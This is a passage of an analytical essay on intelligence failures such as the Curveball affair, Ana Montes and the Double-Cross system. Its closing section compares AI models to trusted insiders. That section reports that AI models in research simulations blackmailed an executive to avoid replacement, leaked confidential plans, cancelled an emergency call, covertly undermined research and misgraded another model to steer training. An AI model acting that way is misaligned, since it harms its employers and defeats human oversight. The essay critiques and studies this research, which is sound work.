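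WINPAC's analysts knew about these problems and still trusted his information. They could reasonably think a heavy drinker might still have worked in a weapons plant, and the Commission agreed that the early signs suggested instability more than dishonesty. But instability was also a reason to check his story more carefully, and the analysts did not pass the warning on to readers.

A message in April 2002 was harder to interpret that way. Another foreign service that received Curveball's reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that it had noticed inconsistencies and thought some of his behaviour was “typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators”. Analysts could still find the message encouraging, because the service continued to support his reporting officially.

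The strongest evidence against Curveball's story came from satellite pictures of the site, which showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Two foreign services noted this in 2001. WINPAC's analysts set the evidence aside because it did not fit the rest of his account, and they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying satellite pictures.

Analysts explained other missing evidence the same way. When satellites found no mobile equipment at a site that another informant had named, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it. A CIA memorandum treated years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the production units were "well hidden". Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the explanation was not absurd, but analysts used it to dismiss every result that might have proved them wrong. Angleton had protected his theory about Nosenko in much the same way.

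### The sources that seemed to agree

The CIA's confidence also rested on three other human sources who appeared to support Curveball.

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What happened to the source's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA and the Defense HUMINT Service recalled them in 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He took back his claims in October 2003, but nobody recalled the report |
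| A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | One, in early 2002 | The Defense HUMINT Service declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but analysts were using his report again by July |
| A fourth source | One, about units on trucks and railway cars | The Commission judged that his information, too, was problematic |

The exile group's defector had described research laboratories, not factories, so his report would not have confirmed Curveball's main claim even if it were true. The Defense HUMINT Service had not attached its warning about the defector to his report, so an analyst who found the report later had to remember the warning and recognise that it concerned the same man.

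In December 2002 a CIA official listed the other reasons for believing Curveball, but none was independent evidence that the mobile weapons factories existed. Satellite pictures confirmed the existence and layout of facilities he had described, which showed that he might have visited them but not that anyone had made weapons there. American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked, so such a factory was possible. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation, so Iraq had at least considered the idea. Several foreign services had agreed in 2001 that the core of the reporting was reliable, but they were all assessing his story.

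After the invasion, officials again let Curveball corroborate his own reports. In the spring of 2003 American and allied forces found two suspicious trailers in Iraq. Officials showed Curveball photographs of them, and he picked out components that he said resembled those he had described. In May the CIA said the trailers were probably mobile weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the post-war search for weapons, later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

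### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is supposed to be the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a subject. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the agencies produced the one on Iraq in three weeks, much faster than normal, and delivered it ten days before Congress voted to authorise force.

In the key judgements of *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies stated as fact that “Baghdad has mobile facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW [biological warfare] agents”. They added that these units could probably produce, within three to six months, as much agent as Iraq had made in total before the Gulf War. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed biological weapons, but also acknowledged that they lacked specific information on many important aspects of Iraq's programmes.

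The estimate should have made clear how much depended on one man. Instead, it attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources and described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence agencies considered credible. Analysts apparently used "credible" to mean only that his information was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy. The estimate did not mention that the agencies had never had direct access to him, or that his handlers were having serious trouble.

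The agencies had been more careful in December 2000, when they wrote that “credible reporting from a single source suggests” that Iraq had produced biological agents, and warned that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 WINPAC was stating that Iraq “continues to produce” at least three agents. WINPAC based this judgement on Curveball too. He had made more reports by then, but nobody had established that he was telling the truth.

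### Where the State Department dissented

The estimate also shows that independent analysts could correct some errors but not others. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) formally disagreed with most other agencies, which thought Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, largely because it was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium. INR thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. It found no compelling case for a coordinated nuclear programme, though it believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain its nuclear capabilities.

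INR rejected one false claim in the estimate but accepted another, about biological weapons, without recording a disagreement. No other agency recorded one either.

A likely reason is that the two claims gave INR different things to examine. INR relied for much of its dissent on experts at the Department of Energy, who could study the tubes' specifications and judge whether they would work in a centrifuge. The tubes also had the same dimensions and material as rocket parts Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Air Force similarly used its knowledge of aircraft to object to the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. It pointed out that the new drone was small and better suited to reconnaissance.

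INR had no comparable way to test the claim about mobile factories. It relied on the same Curveball reports as everyone else, and it knew less about the doubts because the CIA did not share its internal messages about his behaviour with analysts outside the agency. INR's agreement therefore gave readers little more reason to believe the factories existed. Independent judgement helps less when all the analysts receive the same false information and only some receive the warnings.

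This is only one comparison, and INR's analysts may also have accepted the biological claim because they shared the general belief that Iraq had kept such weapons. Their actions after the invasion support the first explanation. Prados notes that within days of the May 2003 paper on the captured trailers, INR objected to calling them weapons laboratories, and this time the evidence was physical.

Technical independence was not always enough either. The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts told the Commission that the department “didn’t want to come out before the war” and say otherwise, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

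### The disputed warnings before Powell's speech

In the autumn of 2002 the CIA tried again to get access to Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European division, had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington in late September or early October. By Drumheller's account, the representative told him that Curveball was “crazy”, had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment.

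George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, gave a different version in his memoir. He wrote that the BND representative denied having called Curveball a fabricator and remembered warning only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that milder warning contradicted the impression the estimate gave readers.

Drumheller said he passed the information to his superiors, his staff and WINPAC. At the time he thought it “no big deal” because he assumed the agencies had other good sources on Iraq's biological weapons. He did not learn how much depended on Curveball until early 2003.

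Officials discussed the doubts most fully on 19 December, at a meeting called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. His reporting had improved markedly over time, then declined after he received the German equivalent of a green card. Some of his knowledge could have come from published material. A WINPAC analyst replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and corroborated, and questioned whether Henoch knew them well enough to judge.

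McLaughlin's assistant regarded the analyst as “master of the case”. In his summary, the assistant played down Henoch's objections, though he acknowledged that legitimate questions remained and that the BND might be lowering its opinion of the source. WINPAC had already used Curveball's claims in the estimate and, as Prados observes, now had a stake in his being right. The assistant was relying on people who would have to admit a serious mistake if Henoch won the argument.

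Henoch said she then took her doubts to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, who told her analysts should make the judgement. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed with that advice. The Defense HUMINT Service had given the same answer. Officers who handled sources were leaving validation to analysts, who had never met Curveball.

On 20 December the BND again refused access to Curveball, but it allowed the United States to use his information publicly as long as his identity was protected. Tenet later said he had been told only about the permission and had never seen the BND's letter. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that the BND had been unable to verify Curveball's reports. The station called him “problematical” and urged serious thought before using him on such an important subject.

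By then Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was preparing to present the American case to the UN Security Council. He and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful claims. Drumheller said he crossed out Curveball's material in a draft and told McLaughlin that the man might be a fabricator. He remembered McLaughlin answering, “Oh my! I hope that’s not true.”

McLaughlin did not recall the conversation, and his official calendar showed no such meeting, but Henoch and Pavitt remembered Drumheller telling them about it around that time. McLaughlin did remember asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball and receiving strong assurances. Drumheller also said he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet agreed they had spoken but said he had only wanted a telephone number.

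The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case against Curveball. It noticed that the criticism became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that anyone at the top of the CIA passed the doubts to Powell. Prados, however, finds Tenet's and McLaughlin's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

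One warning came from the official who had met Curveball in 2000. On 4 February he read the draft speech and emailed a manager on the CIA's Iraq task force about Curveball's hangover, the BND's difficulties and the weak supporting sources. The manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. He offered to discuss the problem but took it no further. He later explained that he had heard these concerns many times and assumed WINPAC had resolved them.

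The next day Powell told the Security Council about an eyewitness to the mobile factories and said other sources had corroborated him. One of those sources was the defector the Defense HUMINT Service had declared a fabricator nine months earlier. An official from that service who knew about the warning had attended two meetings to prepare the speech, but had not realised that the information came from this defector.

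### The collapse of Curveball's story

After the invasion, American analysts could question people who had known Curveball in Iraq. The supposed designers of the mobile factories did not know who he was. His supervisors confirmed that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. His relatives said he had been abroad at the time of the supposed 1998 accident, and travel records confirmed it. By the end of October 2003, the WINPAC analysts who had made these inquiries considered his reporting "all false".

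CIA managers took another seven months to withdraw it. Some wanted to wait until the search in Iraq was over or until the CIA could interview Curveball. Analysts said their managers also worried about how withdrawing it would look to the agency's leaders and the White House. One analyst argued that Curveball had lied. His director accused him of “making waves”, and he had to leave his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The CIA interviewed Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall in the satellite pictures. In May the agency formally declared his reports fabricated.

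Even then, correcting the record was difficult. The Commission found that the agencies had no electronic system for tracing which papers and briefings had relied on which source. As in the Ames case, they could identify the bad source more easily than they could find all the judgements based on his reports.

In February 2011 Janabi admitted to the Guardian that he made up the trucks and the secret factories. He said he had watched in shock as officials used his story to justify the war, according to a reprint by Common Dreams (2011). But RFE/RL also quotes him defending the lie: “I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime.” He added that he and his sons were proud of it. In 2012 he told the BBC that he had invented all the crucial evidence, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012).

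The CIA had suspected that Curveball simply wanted permanent asylum. This fits Henoch's observation that Curveball became less helpful once he could stay in Germany. He may have had both motives, but the political one makes him look better, and he offered it only after Saddam Hussein had fallen. The CIA found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or any other organisation had directed him, so he was not a controlled source.

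### The estimate without Curveball

Without Curveball, the agencies would probably still have believed Iraq was working on biological weapons, as they had in 1999, but they would have had much less reason to state that it had mobile factories. An INR analyst later said that without Curveball's reports, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive to build such a programme and was trying to buy parts for it.

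The National Intelligence Council's July 2002 draft paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, already stated that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological agents. The certainty therefore predated the October estimate, but it may still have depended on Curveball, who by then had been supplying reports for more than two years.

Curveball also influenced the judgment on chemical weapons, though he was not the main source on them. A CIA analyst told the Commission that “much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence”, meaning that belief in the hidden biological factories made specialists surer that Iraq was also hiding chemical weapons. But the main evidence for renewed chemical production was satellite pictures of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Without Curveball, analysts would still have had those pictures and would probably have misread them, though with somewhat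 less confidence.

The nuclear judgement rested mainly on the aluminium tubes, and not on Curveball. The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger drew on forged documents, which the CIA did not examine properly for months. The Commission concluded that the biological failure, too, came first from strong assumptions about Iraq, which made analysts willing to accept Curveball's reports as sufficient proof. Those assumptions were a second shared dependency, and they would have remained even if he had never left Iraq.

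Political pressure is harder to assess. The Commission found no evidence that policymakers had made analysts change their judgements, though it acknowledged that the atmosphere did not encourage scepticism. Its mandate covered the performance of the intelligence agencies, not how policymakers used the intelligence. In *You Can’t Handle the Truth* (2005), Cirincione objected that it did not question the president or vice-president. He argued that poor analysis could not explain why the estimates suddenly became much more certain in 2002, because the same managers had used the same methods in earlier years.

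The argument that pressure for war shaped the estimates is a fair challenge to the Commission, but it fits the chemical estimate better than the biological one. The agencies had begun raising their assessment of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, soon after Curveball's first reports and before George W. Bush took office, so pressure for war cannot explain that first change. It might help explain why the remaining caveats disappeared in 2002 and why officers with doubts saw little point in pressing them.

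The inquiries into the intelligence could not determine whether the war would have happened without Curveball. Powell would have lost his eyewitness and his most vivid claim about biological weapons, but he would still have had the tubes, the pictures of trucks, and an administration that wanted him to make the case.

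## How far these cases support a general lesson

Investigators could reconstruct the Curveball affair in detail because the weapons he described did not exist and the United States had gone to war partly over them. Philby, Ames and Hanssen are famous because they did great damage and were eventually exposed. Cases chosen for these reasons tend to show one person harming much of an intelligence system, whether or not that usually happens.

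Suppose 100 insiders betray their services, and ten of them damage several functions at once. Official inquiries and historians will write mostly about those ten. A reader who knows only the four best-documented cases could conclude that the damage normally spreads across functions, although it did so in only ten of the 100 cases.

### The missing cases

Some insiders are missing from the histories because they did little harm. A clerk who can open only one set of files may sell a few of them, get caught and go to prison without a public inquiry. If his employer limited his access on purpose, the precaution worked, but few people will hear of it. Leaving out such cases makes widespread damage look more common than it is.

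Undetected moles are missing too, and the effect of their absence is harder to judge. Some may have done more damage than Philby because they suppressed the evidence. Others may have passed on so little that nobody noticed. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) examined the case of Ana Montes, an American analyst who spied for Cuba. One counterintelligence official told the inspectors, “We only really catch the dumb spies”. Christopher Simmons, who worked against Cuban intelligence at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), estimated that at least six more Cuban agents like Montes could be working undetected in the American government, according to The Washington Times (2007). This was a personal estimate, and nobody can check it.

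### A count of known American spies

A broader list of spies helps with part of the problem. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted spies, but she included people who defected or died before trial if the evidence against them was clear.

Few of the 209 resembled Philby. Only 60 of them, or 29 per cent, worked in communications or intelligence when they began spying, and 62 had no security clearance. A third of those 62 relied on an accomplice with access to secrets. Those who began after 1990 included a truck driver, a taekwondo instructor and a pizza parlour clerk. About a quarter of that group were caught before they had passed on anything.

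A spy can also do great harm within one function. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, spied for the Soviet Union for nearly two decades and sold it the keys to naval codes. He compromised an enormous number of messages, though he had no role in vetting sources, writing assessments or briefing the president.

These figures suggest that most known spies were poorly placed to corrupt several functions, but they don't show what share of them did so. Herbig's tables sort people by job, clearance, method and motive, but not by which intelligence functions they damaged. The tables also record only the job each person held when they began spying, and some later moved to other jobs. Montes, for example, was a paralegal when she agreed to spy and later became an intelligence analyst.

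### Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency

In 1984 Montes worked at the Justice Department, where she helped decide which government records the public could see. She was angry about American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. A fellow student at Johns Hopkins University introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer, and over dinner in New York she agreed to help. She secretly visited Cuba the following March.

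The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the classified information Ana Montes could see at the Justice Department was narrow and historical, and that she could read a document only when a task required it. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency as an analyst in September 1985. She always denied that the Cubans had told her to apply, but her lawyer said during plea negotiations that they had.

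At DIA she worked first on Central America and from 1993 on Cuba. She wrote assessments, helped with directives on what human sources should try to find out about Cuba, and briefed senior officials. Her job therefore involved analysis, collection and informing policymakers. She memorised what she read rather than carrying documents out of the building, wrote it down later, and met Cuban officers in Washington restaurants every two or three weeks.

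Montes did damage well beyond her own reports. SpyTalk's *The Perfect Spy Was a Cuban Agent* reports that she exposed at least four American agents in Cuba. Michelle Van Cleave, who headed American counterintelligence when officials completed the damage assessment, told a U.S. House hearing in 2012 that Montes had compromised virtually everything the United States knew about Cuba.

Other claims are less certain. *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight*, published by the Center for Free Cuba, which opposes the Cuban government, links her to a 1987 attack in El Salvador that killed 65 Salvadoran soldiers and an American. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who pursued her, wrote that he did not know whether she had betrayed information about that attack.

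In February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two light aircraft flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The next morning DIA called in Montes, who was spying for Cuba, and she spent about two weeks as an expert adviser to a Pentagon task force on the crisis. A colleague found her behaviour odd and reported her that April, suspecting that Cuba had staged events around the shootdown to sway American opinion. A DIA agent interviewed her in November but could not substantiate the allegation.

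### What the inspector general found

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General published its findings on Montes with heavy redactions, but the readable parts describe failures much like those in the Ames and Hanssen cases. DIA did not use a polygraph to screen applicants. In 1986 a background investigation raised doubts about Montes's trustworthiness, but officials could not agree whether this was a security or a personnel matter, and they took no formal action. In 1991 she admitted that she had misreported an incident from her past when she applied. A reviewer still had some concern about her honesty, but DIA renewed her access, and she later passed a polygraph.

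By 1998 investigators knew that Cuba had an agent somewhere in the American government. At first they thought the agent most likely worked for the CIA, the same assumption the FBI made during its search for Hanssen. The inspectors blamed poor information sharing on rivalry between agencies, personal rancour and management indifference, of which they counted at least 11 examples. DIA's own investigators began to suspect Montes in 2000 but had no standard procedure for such cases. They tried to persuade the FBI through informal contacts, but a formal written referral might have brought a faster response.

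Once the FBI accepted Montes as a suspect, the agencies cooperated well. They arrested her on 21 September 2001, partly because DIA's director did not want her to learn about the coming operations in Afghanistan. She pleaded guilty and received a 25-year sentence.

### Whether Montes bent American judgements

The inspector general's findings cover security and the investigation, but not whether Montes slanted her analysis, which became a political question. A 1998 report drawing on several intelligence agencies concluded that Cuba posed no significant military threat to the United States. According to the blog post *The Cuba "Threat" (Part 2)* (Mambi Watch, 2008), John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, complained in 2002 that the report underplayed the danger, and he blamed Montes. The Washington Times (2003) reported that officials were checking for slant in every report she had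 helped write.

Van Cleave, who oversaw the damage assessment, told Congress that Montes had influenced estimates through conversations with colleagues. Her testimony deserves weight because of that role, but she offered no example. Conversations leave less evidence than written reports, so a check of everything Montes wrote could miss this kind of influence. *Cuban Spy Damage* (Gertz, 2006) reported that the classified assessment described another form of influence, in which Montes told Havana how its disinformation was being received. Cuba could then improve its false stories even if Montes never wrote a misleading sentence.

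Philip Peters, a Cuba specialist who knew Montes, reviewed Carmichael's book and the public evidence in the Lexington Institute's *“True Believer” Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*. He found that Carmichael offered only conjecture that Montes had slanted her analysis. Brian Latell, formerly the CIA's top analyst on Latin America, had given two specific examples. Montes accepted Cuba's explanation that it had convicted senior officers in 1989 for drug trafficking, while Latell thought the government was purging rivals. In 1993 she argued, against the evidence then available, that the Cuban military wanted closer relations with the United States.

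Honest analysts make mistakes like these too. Peters also pointed out that the government did not revise the 1998 report after her arrest, although a more alarming assessment would have suited the Bush administration. This is fairly good evidence that the main conclusion did not depend on her. It is weaker evidence about smaller judgements, because there may have been no reason to revisit them.

Montes said she tried not to write anything she could not support with available intelligence. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but such caution would also have protected her from suspicion. Cuba had become much weaker after it lost Soviet support, so an honest analyst and a Cuban agent could both have called its forces a small threat. The public evidence shows that she was in a position to distort American judgements and probably influenced some of them, but it does not show that she changed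 an important one.

### The Double-Cross system

The clearest example of an opponent controlling what analysts believed is Britain's deception of Germany in the Second World War. MI5 controlled the network of spies that German military intelligence, the Abwehr, thought it had in Britain. Some of the agents had agreed to work for Britain after MI5 caught them, and others had wanted to deceive Germany from the start. The Twenty Committee approved what the agents told the Germans. Its chairman, the Oxford historian John Masterman, later wrote that Britain had actively run Germany's espionage system in the country.

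Much of the information the agents fed the Abwehr was true. Sometimes an agent sent an important, accurate warning timed to arrive too late to be useful, which improved his reputation and did little harm. Decoded Abwehr messages gave MI5 the kind of feedback that later worried Angleton.

In 1944 the Allies planned to land in Normandy and wanted Germany to expect the main attack near Calais. They invented a large army group in south-east England under General George Patton. No single agent gave Germany the whole false plan. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 called Garbo, passed on troop sightings from a network of informants he and his case officer had made up. Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer called Brutus, claimed to work with the army group's headquarters and described its structure. Fake radio traffic supported both men's reports.

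German analysts pieced together the agents' reports themselves, which probably made the false picture more convincing. Because the same British planners had coordinated the reports, comparing one agent's with another's, normally a sensible check, only strengthened that picture. The Abwehr officers who handled the agents also had little incentive to doubt them, since their own reputations depended on the network.

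On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come. The message reached the German high command, which held back armoured reinforcements, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much of this the agents caused. Many German commanders already expected an attack at Calais because it was the shortest crossing, and Allied bombing made it hard to move troops anyway. As with Curveball, the false reports supported what the analysts were already inclined to believe.

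Britain kept the system largely secret until Masterman published his account in 1972, so a historian listing the great intelligence failures before then would probably have left it out. Cuba also ran a double-agent programme against American intelligence from 1978 to 1987, which the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General called highly effective. It came to light when a Cuban officer defected, and might otherwise have lasted much longer.

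### Possibility, frequency and cause

People can draw three conclusions from these cases: that one insider or source can damage several intelligence functions, that this happens often, and that concentrated trust, rather than poor management, causes it.

Several well-documented cases provide strong evidence that one trusted insider can compromise several intelligence functions at once, and a single case would be enough to show that it can happen. Philby handled the warning about himself and then explained why the defector had disappeared. Ames helped the KGB remove genuine sources and plant false ones. Montes betrayed secrets about Cuba while advising the Pentagon on Cuba. These cases differ in country, decade and motive, so the problem is not confined to one badly run agency.

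These cases provide almost no evidence of how often one insider compromises several intelligence functions at once. The famous spies are a biased sample, and even the broader list of 209 spies does not record how far the damage spread. The list does suggest that most known spies began in jobs that gave them little chance to compromise several functions. An organisation could reasonably guard against a rare failure if the damage would be severe enough, but Philby and Ames are not evidence that the failure is common.

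The hardest question is whether poor management caused the damage. Investigators found poor management almost everywhere they looked, and better managers might have prevented most of the harm. But investigators usually have to recommend improvements, so they look for faults that someone can fix. In the Montes case, inspectors read 250,000 pages of documents, and a search that large would find some ignored rules and petty rivalries in most large organisations. To show that these faults caused the damage, one would need to know how often similar agencies had the same faults and suffered no such damage.

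Montes's position clearly affected how much damage she could do. She had the same loyalties at the Justice Department and at DIA, but her Justice job gave her narrow access, while her DIA job let her influence several functions. The comparison is limited because she spied for less than a year before she changed jobs.

Philby's handling of the Volkov case is the best evidence that concentrated trust can be dangerous even under competent managers, since a sensible chief who did not suspect him might also have given it to him. Hanssen's case suggests poor management more than concentrated trust, because the FBI failed to restrict what he could read even though it had not chosen to make him central to its work.

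Trust became concentrated in Curveball through poor management, because each office that could have checked him left the job to another. The Germans in 1944 believed they had many agents and could not see that these all depended on a single source in London. An organisation can therefore concentrate trust without deciding to.

Government files could help separate these causes. Researchers could record how many functions each known spy's job touched and how well the agency supervised them, then see which better predicted the damage. Secrecy makes this difficult even for officials. Congress told the Pentagon's inspector general to model the Montes review on the Hanssen inquiry, but the Justice Department refused repeated requests for the classified Hanssen report.

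## Where an AI system resembles a trusted insider and where it does not

Several writers argue that organisations should treat an AI model as an insider, even though it has no motive like Philby's cause, Ames's debts or Montes's objection to American policy in Nicaragua. Their argument depends on what a model can access and how much people rely on it, so it fits some AI systems much better than others, and hardly applies to a chatbot that answers questions about office parking.

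### The case for treating a model as an insider

An analyst might start the day with a brief that an AI model has prepared from classified reports. The model has left out some reports, ranked the rest, and set the level of doubt in the brief. Graves compares AI with Philby because of this power to select information. The analyst may reason well from the brief and still reach the wrong conclusion. Menzies was in a similar position after Volkov disappeared, because Philby had omitted the theory of a tip-off from his report.

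Graves also uses an example without a traitor. Before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israeli intelligence had reports of their preparations but played them down because it assumed that Egypt would wait until it had air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. A model that ranked reports by a mistaken assumption could mislead every analyst who used it. However, Graves's morning brief is imaginary, and she gives no case of an AI model misleading an intelligence agency in this way.

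Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, apply existing American policy on insider risk to AI models. Under that policy, insider risk involves authorised access and an action that could damage national security. The American military has put models on classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used its AI platform, GenAI.mil. In research settings, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and attempted blackmail, and they also make mistakes, which the policy covers too.

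Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from AI models is “functionally indistinguishable” from the risk from human staff, which goes further than their evidence. They show that a model can fit the definition of an insider, but the definition is broad enough to include a clerk who emails a file to the wrong person. They also acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a hostile test may not do so in ordinary use. It is harder to dispute their practical point that agencies already run programmes to spot human insiders, so a model with the same access as the clerk may get less scrutiny.

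*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) starts from personnel security, the work of deciding whom to trust with access and checking that they still deserve it. Martin used to head the British government body responsible for advice on this. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest that "entity" would work equally well in place of "person". They then apply to AI five characteristics that vary among human insiders.

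| Characteristic | Example from the spy cases | How it could apply to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality: whether the insider does harm knowingly | Ames named sources to the KGB to protect himself | A harmful aim could come from the model's instructions, or emerge without anyone planning it |
| External influence: whether someone else directs the insider | Philby worked for Soviet controllers | An outsider could manipulate the model |
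| Covertness: how well the insider hides | Hanssen concealed his name even from the KGB | People find models hard to understand, so they may miss the signs of a fault |
| Timing: when the insider turns | Philby before he joined MI6, Ames after he joined the CIA | The fault could be present when the organisation installs the model, or appear after new data or changed instructions |
| Access: what the insider can reach | Hanssen read thousands of documents unrelated to his job | Models tend to see far more information than one employee does, and their access can grow |

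Martin and Mercer also list four qualities that make a person trustworthy. Three of them (integrity, competence and consistency) carry over to AI reasonably well, but it is less clear whether the fourth, benign intentions, does. Personnel security is also a weak foundation, since they concede that many of its practices have little evidence behind them and that practitioners still struggle to predict which employees will turn against their employer. The CIA's experience with polygraphs supports this.

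*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes this comparison furthest. It argues that the most dangerous human insiders have absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals. They seem loyal, pass security checks and do good work until an unfamiliar situation exposes the error. A model could acquire a similar fault in training, and the survey concludes that no test before deployment could find it, because by definition the model behaves correctly when tested.

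None of the moles in these cases fits that description. Philby, Ames, Hanssen and Montes understood their employers' goals but worked for the other side. The claim about testing also holds only for a model whose fault never shows in any test, and real faults may show in some. If passing a test can never count in a model's favour, no test result can count against the theory, which was also the defect in Angleton's theory about Nosenko.

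Companies have also begun to describe AI in terms of insider risk. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that insider risk from AI came up at 95 per cent of companies in a survey of 600 security chiefs. The survey came from Trellix, which sells security products and has an interest in the result.

### The experiment in simulated companies

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment on 16 AI models from several developers. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the design. The researchers told each model that it was working for a company as an email agent, a program that can read and send messages by itself. They often gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. That company, its staff and their emails were fictional.

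In one scenario, the model read that Kyle, an executive, was about to replace it and was having an affair. Some versions included emails showing that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind. Five leading models from five companies used blackmail in 79 to 96 per cent of runs.

In another scenario, a competitor asked for confidential plans. Handing them over would serve the model's assigned goal but harm its employer, and the model was under no threat. All 16 models leaked the plans, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent. In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the models cancelled the emergency call about 60 per cent of the time on average.

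The researchers also ran control versions that gave the models no such reason to misbehave. In these, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked anything, in one run out of a hundred. The models were therefore responding to the situation when they leaked and made threats. These controls make the experiment less open to the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming relies on anecdotes and often lacks control conditions, as attempts to teach language to apes did in the 1960s and 1970s.

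The scenarios were contrived. Anthropic said it had set up the tests to limit the models' choices (Fortune, 2025). An employee in a real office rarely has a deadline, a useful secret and nobody else to appeal to, all at once. Salib accepts that without those limits, many of the models would have tried persuasion first.

The models may also have been imitating fiction. They learned from text that includes decades of stories about machines resisting shutdown, and Graves reports that Anthropic now offers this as an explanation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* adds that the company's later training, mostly on ordinary conversations, had failed to remove the behaviour from models acting as agents. On this account, a model could still threaten Kyle without anything like Ames's fear of exposure.

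The researchers went looking for extreme behaviour, so their experiment, like the histories of famous spies, is good evidence that such behaviour can happen, but not of how often it does.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in the test, compared with up to 96 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4. The company found that training on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but adding the model's reasoning about its values to the examples reduced it to 3 per cent. Examples in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less data, and also improved its behaviour on a broader assessment.

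A model can score low on a misbehavior test because it was trained on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after such training, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure and found them, again in simulations. Some models helped a user conceal fraud, and one coached an employee to disclose confidential information. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, a Google model secretly undermined research it had objected to. Only one of the 11 other models acted covertly, and it did so once. The team had adjusted its scenarios to provoke particular models, so the figures are not a fair ranking. They do show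 that a model can pass the blackmail test and fail a different one.

### How a model differs from a human insider

Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* points out that very few employees are spies, but if one copy of a model is scheming, other copies may well be scheming too. This makes an untrustworthy model more dangerous than an untrustworthy employee. The colleague who reported Ames's money and the brother-in-law who reported Hanssen were useful because they did not share the moles' loyalties. A second copy of a model may share the first copy's loyalties, so it is a much less reliable check.

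This can cause trouble even if the copies don't communicate. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade whether a Claude model had obeyed an instruction that it had in fact refused on ethical grounds. When the researchers said that an honest grade would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade 74 per cent of the time. When they reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 3 per cent. Other companies' models gave far fewer wrong grades, but the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

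Shared dispositions can also help investigators. Catching Ames did not lead the FBI to Hanssen, but investigators who find a fault in one copy of a model know to look for it in all the others.

A model has no private life, so it has no debts for a foreign service to exploit and cannot meet a handler outside work. But a model that does all its work inside one organisation also leaves no equivalent of the evidence that exposed human moles, such as Ames's bank deposits and Flora Solomon's memory of Philby. A model is therefore probably less likely to turn than a person, but harder to catch if it does.

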